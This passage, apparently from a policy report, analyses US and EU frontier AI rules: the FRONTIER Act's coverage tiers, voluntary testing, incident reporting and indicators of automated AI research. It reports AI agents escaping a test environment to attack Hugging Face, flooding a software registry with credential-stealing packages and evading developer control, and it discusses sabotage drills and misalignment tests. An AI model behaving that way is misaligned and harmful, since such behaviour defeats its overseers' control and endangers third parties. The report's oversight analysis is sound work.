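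The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt Anthropic and give it an advantage. Of the two complaints, Karpf's is more useful to lawmakers because it identifies details they can fix, such as who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. It also supports stronger law, since Karpf thinks monitoring does not work without government enforcement. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed sensible rules while at times privately warning against measures they consider too burdensome, which is another reason not to take public statements at face value.

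### How the voluntary approach works in practice

Congress is not choosing between regulation and a free market, because the executive branch has already built a system of its own. Trump's order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. The process works like this:

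1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. A developer can ask whether its model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
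4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences first.

The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version has two large gaps. Its test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could excel at biology or AI research and still not qualify. The 30 days also count back from a release to outside partners, so a developer can use a model internally for months before the government sees it.

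According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, supporters argue that a voluntary scheme running now is better than a compulsory one that arrives years late. They have a point about speed, since officials finalised the framework in August, about two months after the order, while Congress had spent almost three years on the Thune and Klobuchar bill. But the White House did not publish the framework, and in mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

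The system also may not be fully voluntary. In June, the administration had public access to Anthropic's Fable revoked. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had in effect created compulsory licensing, as did the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The two think tanks rarely agree on what government should do.

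Unwritten powers also cause problems. Companies can't plan around them, and officials could use them to reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could demand concessions on speech in exchange for allowing a model's release. These are usually arguments against regulation, but they apply just as well to a country with no statute and an active executive.

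The September 29 accord is broader but weaker. It commits each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) both during training and after release, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Each company must also have an internal team to check that these controls work, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Elon Musk, who signed it, called it "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each company grading only its own.

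Trump thinks the companies will behave because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. That incentive works for harms that customers notice and can trace to one company, but less well for a small chance of a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

The accord was still a shift for an administration whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Public opinion probably helped bring it about. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast. More than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The polls show that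 voters want action, but few have a view on what an auditor should measure.

### A simple decision example

Some of this disagreement is about a few quantities. Suppose a law would cost $10 billion in compliance and delayed products. There is a 10% chance that a serious danger is real, and if it is, the law would prevent $200 billion of harm. The expected benefit is then $20 billion, so acting now has an expected net benefit of $10 billion. Acting would break even if the danger were only 5% likely.

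Congress could also wait and pass the law only if evidence shows that the danger is real. This saves the $10 billion in the 90% of cases where there is no danger. The risk is that the evidence comes too late. If q is the chance that it arrives early enough for Congress to pass the law and put it into effect before the harm occurs, waiting is worth:

10% × q × ($200 billion − $10 billion) = q × $19 billion

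Waiting is therefore better than acting now only if q is above about 53%. The table shows how the expected net benefit, in billions of dollars, changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Act now | Wait (q = 30%) | Wait (q = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 5.7 | 15.2 |
| Danger is 2% likely | −6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Avoidable harm is $1 trillion | 90 | 29.7 | 79.2 |
| A law passed now prevents only half the harm | 0 | 5.7 | 15.2 |

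If the possible harm is very large, acting now is better even when the evidence will probably arrive in time. Waiting is better if the danger is unlikely enough, however late the evidence comes. The last row shows the sceptics' strongest case, in which a badly designed early law can be worth nothing even when the danger is real, and it is better to wait and write a better law even when q is low.

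The value of q depends on how much warning there is and how long legislation takes. If a dangerous capability gives two years' warning and a law takes three years, q is close to zero, and waiting has the same effect as doing nothing. Faster AI progress and gridlock in Congress both lower q. An incident like the Hugging Face attack, which revealed a danger while doing limited damage, can raise q.

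A reporting law can raise q too. Suppose it costs $1 billion, prevents no harm by itself, and raises q from 40% to 70%. Waiting to pass the stricter law is then worth $13.3 billion instead of $7.6 billion. Subtracting the cost of the reporting law leaves $12.3 billion, which is better than passing the stricter law immediately. But if AI is moving so fast that reporting raises q only to 50%, the net value is $8.5 billion and the stricter law should come first. Amodei's change of mind fits this pattern, since in 2024 he thought there was time to learn and he no longer does.

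The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a 2024 essay in which they argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The example partly supports their worry, because lowering the probability from 10% to 2% reverses the answer, and experts disagree by much more than that. The example is most useful for finding out what two people disagree about, because someone who thinks the danger is unlikely needs different evidence from someone who thinks Congress would write a bad law.

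### Measures both sides can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that people on both sides of the argument support. Transparency is the easiest to justify because it costs little compared with licensing and produces evidence that each side expects will support its view. Lawmakers will find out sooner if companies are approaching recursive self-improvement. If AI is a normal technology, the reports will contain little of concern and Congress can forgo strict rules.

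A legal "safe harbour" would stop AI companies from suing or banning outside researchers who test their models in good faith. It would not create a new regulator or restrict any product, and it would make the government less dependent on what companies choose to publish.

Investment in resilience should appeal to both sides because better-defended hospitals and power grids are useful whether an attack comes from an AI agent, a criminal or a foreign government. Trump's June order already directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools. Congress would have to supply most of the money. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has a poor record on this kind of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate over several years.

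Both sides also need the government to be able to measure what models can do, because an agency that can test models well can help enforce strict rules and can also tell Congress if they are unnecessary. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June order rules out compulsory licensing while building the tests that such licensing would need. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from LawAI, argues more broadly for building this kind of capacity early, while it is still uncertain what the most advanced AI will be able to do.

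Written limits on powers the executive already uses could attract an even wider coalition. People who want more oversight would get a system that does not depend on who is president. People who fear government control would get published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

Agreement is most likely to break down over audits. The companies, the president and many of their critics support audits in principle, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays is very different from one that answers to the government. The accord lets the companies decide which kind to use unless Congress decides for them.

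## Deciding which developers and models a law covers

Before Congress debates who picks the auditors, it has to define which companies must be audited. The definition has to cover a handful of companies, and still fit them several years from now, without also covering hundreds of others. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, contains the most detailed attempt so far.

### The FRONTIER Act and its tiers

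The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put frontier models under the oversight of a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. The bill's main provisions cover public reports on models, incident reporting, audits, licensed independent verification organizations, emergency orders and a limit on state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according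 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. A frontier developer has further duties if it meets tests for both revenue and AI development spending, totaled over the preceding 36 months and including affiliated companies. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below.

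With the Act fully in force, a hypothetical start-up called Halden trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, too few for the Act to cover it. Halden then uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The Act adds later training to the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and Halden becomes a frontier developer. When Halden releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and any risk assessments. If it has a critical safety incident, such as the theft of the model's parameters, it must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce can also suspend Halden's work by emergency order.

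Halden has spent $1.4 billion of its investors' money by this point but earned only $30 million, so it stays in the lowest tier. In March its revenue passes $50 million, and on April 1, the next monthly calculation date, it becomes a large frontier developer. It now has until June 30 to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework, and register with the Under Secretary. Without the registration it may not develop or run a frontier model. It must also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

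Some years later, Halden has spent $12 billion and taken in $4.9 billion in revenue over 36 months, and it still counts only as "large". Once its 36-month revenue passes $5 billion, it has 90 days to hire a licensed verification organization, which judges whether the safeguards themselves are good enough and reports at least every six months.

Under the revenue test, Halden could spend $12 billion and still be in the lowest tier if it never sold anything and used its models only to build better ones. It also would not have to publish a report on its models, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. Of the Act's regular duties, only incident reporting would affect it much. A well-funded company trying to automate its own research could be in much the same position.

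Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends the tiers by arguing that tying coverage to large investments in AI spares smaller innovators from red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That is a good reason for the spending test but not for the revenue test, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small. The June draft, which covered only frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026), would have missed more companies of this kind. Congress could close the gap by dropping the revenue test.

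### Four ways to draw the line

Training computation is the easiest test to apply. A company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and inspectors can check the figure against chip counts and cloud bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

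A compute threshold covers a very large model whoever builds it, including a company with no revenue. But it counts only training, and a system can also become more capable when a model is allowed to think for longer, given better tools or run as a thousand copies working together. A firm could also stay under the threshold by stopping training at 9 × 10^25 operations, or by training a small model on the outputs of a bigger one (distillation). The FRONTIER Act's rule for counting compute doesn't mention the computation used to produce those outputs.

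Company size or spending is a better guide to who can afford lawyers and auditors than to whose models are dangerous. A start-up with an excellent model and few customers falls below the threshold, while a rich company with a mediocre model may be well above it. Firms can stay small on paper by delaying sales, or by attributing the cost of shared data centres to serving customers, which the FRONTIER Act does not list as development spending. A developer could also book its revenue in a subsidiary it owns directly. The Act defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out such a subsidiary.

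Money tests can also go wrong over time. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that followed the Hugging Face attack, covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a model can be trained with more of it before the bill would cover it. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the revenue must come from that particular model, a new one would not be covered because it had no sales the year before.

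Measured capability comes closest to what worries lawmakers. A law could apply to any model that can, for example, break into a well-defended network without help, regardless of how much computation was used to develop it. But someone has to test a model to know whether the law covers it. Under President Trump's June order, a developer can avoid finding out by not requesting the government's cyber test. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A firm that wanted a low score could test briefly with poor tools, or train the model to refuse the kinds of tasks in the test.

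A rule based on internal use would cover models that the public never sees, such as the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered that attack, because the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. But an internal-use rule alone would apply to any business that runs AI on its own computers, so it also needs a threshold for computation or capability. A firm might avoid the rule by moving the research to a contractor or calling the work an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness. It does not count lending a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment, so a developer could postpone the public report by running a long "test" with selected partners.

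Combining these criteria helps because they have different weaknesses. A law could use computation to determine, with little effort, which companies have to test their models, and then use the test results to determine which of them face the strictest duties. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. Its tiers depend entirely on computation and money, although Saxena describes it as setting obligations according to what a system can do. Capability matters later, when a large developer's own framework has to identify the abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

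### How a dangerous capability gets under a fixed line

Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Suppose the first model that can shut down a power company's network by itself takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train, 40 times the legal threshold. The table shows how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model later, if efficiency improves at that pace or at half that pace.

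| Months later | Operations needed, doubling every 4.5 months | Operations needed, doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 12 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 18 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 24 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^26 |

If the compute needed for the capability keeps falling at the current pace, it will drop below the 10^26 threshold after two years, or after four at half that pace. A threshold of 10^25, like the European Union's, would cover the capability for about 15 months longer at the current pace. The rate is an average across many skills, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

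The law would still cover the leading companies, because they keep training larger models. But it would miss newcomers that reach the same capability later, which matters most if a newcomer gives its model away.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise it. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. The required review, at least every two years, covers only whether an increase is warranted. Yet the Act requires the Under Secretary to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, and in the example above those advances are a reason to lower the threshold.

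Raising the threshold can be useful because, as chips get cheaper, a university or a small company may be able to afford 10^26 operations for a model that is nowhere near the frontier. The one-way rule also stops an official from extending the law to companies that Congress never meant to regulate, which matters to people who distrust regulators. But Congress would have to pass an amendment to keep covering a capability once developers can reach it with less compute than the threshold.

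Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. Like any other law, a joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature. Lawmakers would at least have a worked-out proposal to vote on, but if they took a year over it, training would have become about six times as efficient by then.

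### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Once a developer is covered, the definition of catastrophic risk limits what it has to look for. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

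- given help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Lawyers could argue for years about what counts as a "single incident". For example, if an agent stole $2 million from each of 1,000 small businesses, the $2 billion total could be treated as the result of one incident or 1,000. Losses from falling share prices do not count as property damage, however large they are.

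The definition excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its chatbot by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same dangerous advice. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the same exclusions.

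The list of harms does not include self-improvement. An AI system could design a much better successor without killing anyone, stealing anything or escaping its developer's control. A developer would have to consider automated research only if it could foresee that research leading to one of the listed harms. A careful company would probably consider it anyway, but a less careful one could reasonably read the definition as excluding it. By contrast, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight to analyse "automated AI development capabilities".

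### Open-weight and foreign models

The FRONTIER Act applies to a company that publishes a frontier model's parameters. Publication counts as deployment, so the company has to issue a report, and releasing the parameters of an existing model can require a new report.

It is much less clear whether the Act covers someone who downloads the model and changes it. Suppose a two-person firm takes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and removes its safeguards with a few hours of extra training. The Act counts the original training together with later modifications, so the altered model is still a frontier model, but the firm has duties only if it counts as having "trained" one. If so, thousands of hobbyists could become frontier developers, with federal reporting duties and fines of up to $1 million a day. If not, the people who made the model dangerous have no duties under the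 Act, and the original developer can't control what they do. A narrower rule could cover only modifications that remove safeguards or add a dangerous capability, though officials would struggle to find everyone who makes them.

The Act's wording includes foreign developers, because it covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States risks losing customers and revenue there if it doesn't comply. But a laboratory abroad that posts its model online for free may have no American customers or revenue to lose, and American officials would have little way to check how much computation it used. Better methods or distillation may also have kept the model under 10^26 operations. By Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, such a model could be only months behind one that American law restricts.

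## Making developers report what AI does inside the company

Lawmakers have to decide when a covered developer's duties begin. If they begin at release, they come too late for a model that is already doing research inside the company, and they never apply to a model the company keeps for its own use.

Officials can learn a good deal about a released model even if the company says little, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that none of this happens with a model that only staff can use. Internal models can also carry more risk than public ones, because companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code and start training runs. An internal model may not even have a launch date, because a few researchers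 can start trying it out and the company can gradually come to depend on it.

For this period, lawmakers can demand figures on how much research AI does, reports of safety incidents, and records of how the company decided to use a model internally.

### Indicators of automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some of the distortions in the table rely on weaknesses the paper describes, and others are easy ways to get a convenient number.

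| Indicator | What it measures | How a firm could distort it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does tasks such as repeating a published experiment | Publish only convenient scores, or train on leaked questions | Scores rise for choosing ideas as well as for coding |
| Team trials | Results of AI alone, people alone and both together | Pick tasks or people that favour one side | AI alone beats mixed teams |
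| Sabotage drills | How often monitoring catches an AI that staff told to sabotage research | Use crude sabotage | Monitoring catches less as agents do more |
| Misalignment tests | An AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Train the model on the tests | More misconduct in realistic research work |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | Choose benchmarks with unusual gains | Large gains continue without bigger training runs |
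| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI speeds up their work | Choose who answers and how to word the questions | Capabilities teams speed up more than safety teams |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | Count few decisions as high-stakes | Staff adopt AI recommendations almost unchanged |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Log other work as checking | Staff stop doing research and mainly direct agents |
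| Defects in AI work | Share of AI-written code and analysis with faults, by level of human review | Count a quick glance as a review | More faults get past reviewers |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Monitor less, or call attempts misunderstandings | Attempts become more frequent or serious |
| Research staff | Number of researchers and how widely their performance varies | Reclassify product staff as researchers | Staff numbers fall and progress doesn't |
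| Use of computing power | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Label research agents as customer service | Internal agents grow faster than customer use |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Move costs between research and products | A rise that chip prices and training runs don't explain |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | List approvals that are a formality | AI may start large training runs by itself |

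The indicators are most useful in combination. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion of its $2 billion annual research budget on computing, a capital share of 75%. A year later it spends $3.6 billion out of $4 billion, a share of 90%. Agents may have taken over work from people, or the company may just have done one very large training run. The breakdown of computing power helps show which happened. If the share used by internal agents rose from 5% to 25% while the share serving customers stayed flat, automation is the more likely explanation. If more faults were also getting past reviewers, the company would be losing track of what its agents produce.

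Companies might overstate their level of automation in these figures to impress investors. Chan and colleagues warn that firms could instead understate it to avoid attracting regulators.

Even when companies report honestly, low figures are weak evidence that an acceleration in AI progress is far away. AI tools can make each researcher more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until shortly before it needs no researchers. If people still do one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, automating it could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the indicators. Many indicators also measure automation that has already happened.

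For confidential reporting to governments, Chan and colleagues favour four indicators: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of computing power and capital's share of research spending. Capital share is the easiest to report, since companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. Chan and colleagues suggest governments might collect industry-wide totals to protect company secrets. But with only a handful of frontier companies, a total could hide a sudden acceleration at one of them. An agency looking for early warning would therefore need each company's figures.

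Nobody knows what level of these indicators should cause alarm, a problem that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises for any such measure. For now, the indicators are better suited to prompting questions from officials than to triggering automatic restrictions.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a House bill in August 2026 to collect some of this information. In his office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were handing research over to AI.

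The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set two conditions for the agreements under which developers let the government test their models before release. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, could sign such an agreement only if the developer agreed to disclose, when the director asks, how much AI helped build the model. This could include figures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of the AI's work no person reviewed, and the method behind that estimate. The testing would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research on its own. The director would use the results to track trends.

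Almost everything else in the bill is voluntary. Developers don't have to sign an agreement, and those that do don't have to disclose anything until the director asks. The bill sets no deadline or penalty. Because it covers testing before release, it would not cover a model the company never plans to release. It also doesn't require companies to start measuring anything, so a company with poor records would have less to hand over.

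The conditions could even reduce what the government learns. At present, a company that keeps its research data private can still let CAISI test its model for cyber risks. Under the bill, the director would have to refuse a new agreement on those terms. Congress could avoid this by requiring disclosure from every frontier developer, whether or not it takes part in testing.

New York may be able to act sooner. Its financial regulator can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" when it writes rules for frontier developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The regulator could use those rules to require reporting on some of these indicators without another vote in the legislature.

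### Incident reports in American law

The main existing laws and the FRONTIER Act focus on incidents and risk summaries. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, section 4 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, and the EU AI Act with its code of practice.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
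| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Is harm necessary? | In three of four categories | In three of four categories | In one of four categories | Yes, but official guidance adds serious cyber breaches |
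| Reports on internal use | Quarterly summary from large developers | Quarterly summary from large developers | Quarterly summary from large developers | General description of safety policy |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three American texts also require developers to report an incident to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York rules take effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

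The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats the theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, copies this definition. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and no one was hurt, the company would therefore not have to tell either state.

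Both states' definitions also cover catastrophic harm that has already happened and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. But the deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI argues a developer can't judge with confidence. An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company, as one did in July, may fall outside the definition.

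The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement that an incident cause death or injury, so a company would have to report any theft of parameters or loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies could disagree about whether they have to report an agent that ignores a single instruction.

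When the deadline starts may matter as much as its length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In OpenAI's case, a regulator could argue that the 72 hours began in May, when one team saw the forbidden internet access. That would give companies a strong reason to pass bad news upwards.

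California's penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. For a large developer, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. BillTrack50 gives the higher New York penalties in the table, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce those penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.

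Another House bill, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours. According to PYMNTS, the bill covers attempts by a model to evade human oversight, so a company might have to report an attempt that failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive only anonymised totals once a year, which is too slow to serve as a warning.

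California may tighten its rules. An executive order directs state agencies to recommend a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents. LawAI has proposed replacing judgments about risk with events a company can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of unreleased parameters. It also wants companies to report near misses and to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without a duty to look for incidents, a company could report fewer of them by monitoring its agents less.

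### Europe's definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI products with a specific purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but, according to LawAI, never adapted the definition.

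This is a problem in cases like the Hugging Face attack. The only listed result that might fit is serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. One of their examples is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment, from which LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible and would cover what happened in July, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts.

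Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that never go on sale. Kwon and Casper think it covers most internal models, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use" and treats the models inside them as being on the market. LawAI is less certain. The July attack didn't settle the question because it involved both the unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9.

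OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office, but not the RubyGems incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty was part of the reason. It recommends extending the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, and suggests protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation regulators do. This would probably lead to more reports, though legislators would have to decide whether to protect companies that had ignored earlier warnings.

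### Decisions to use a model internally

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. To learn about a model earlier, officials need to know when a company starts using it and what the company checked beforehand.

In California and New York, a large developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how it reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can decide whether 50 researchers using a model for a month is extensive. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the word, so a developer's framework has to cover any decision to use a model internally.

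Large developers that fail to send their quarterly summary of risks from internal use face the same maximum fines as those that fail to report an incident. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York and the FRONTIER Act allow this only if the regulator agrees.

The state laws require a summary of "any" assessment the company has made, so a company can report less by assessing less, as LawAI points out. The FRONTIER Act refers to "an assessment", which arguably requires the company to carry one out. None of these summaries has to include the underlying test results.

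A model can also change a lot within three months. Kwon and Casper describe one that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day and connects to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but the company doesn't have to disclose anything extra if it considers each change minor. At OpenAI, 59 days passed between the first message from one agent to others and the start of the Hugging Face attack, so both could have happened between two quarterly summaries.

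The EU's AI Office receives a detailed report on a model when it goes on the market. If the developer keeps the model inside the company, the office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety policies.

Kwon and Casper discuss two better ways to trigger a reporting requirement. A law could apply when a model does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This targets the risk well, but officials would depend on the company to tell them when it happens. A limit on the total computing power a model uses internally would be easier to check, but it could cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A practical compromise would be to use permission lists, so that a developer could have to notify the government within a few days of letting a new model start training runs or change the software that monitors it. Companies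 already make these decisions, so reporting them would take little extra work.

Officials also have to know which companies to ask. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model parameters, but the department might not know about a developer that never releases anything. New York and the FRONTIER Act address this by making large developers register, although the register does not show which models they use internally.

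### Whistleblowers

Most of these reports depend on the company telling the truth, and its staff may be the only people who know when it doesn't. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower, covering only the public report on a released model. False incident reports and internal-use summaries would fall under the general federal crime of knowingly lying to the government, but prosecutors would still need a witness or a document to prove the lie.

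SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee whom the company punishes only has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for other legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

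The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who sees the company label research agents as customer service would probably not qualify, nor would an engineer who notices odd network traffic while repairing a server. California's general whistleblower law still protects these employees if they report a violation, but it may not protect them if they report a danger that involves no violation.

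The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists none. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. If Congress requires developers to report automation figures, it should extend whistleblower protections to anyone who helps produce them, including contractors, not just safety staff.

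### Trade secrets, security and the capacity to use reports

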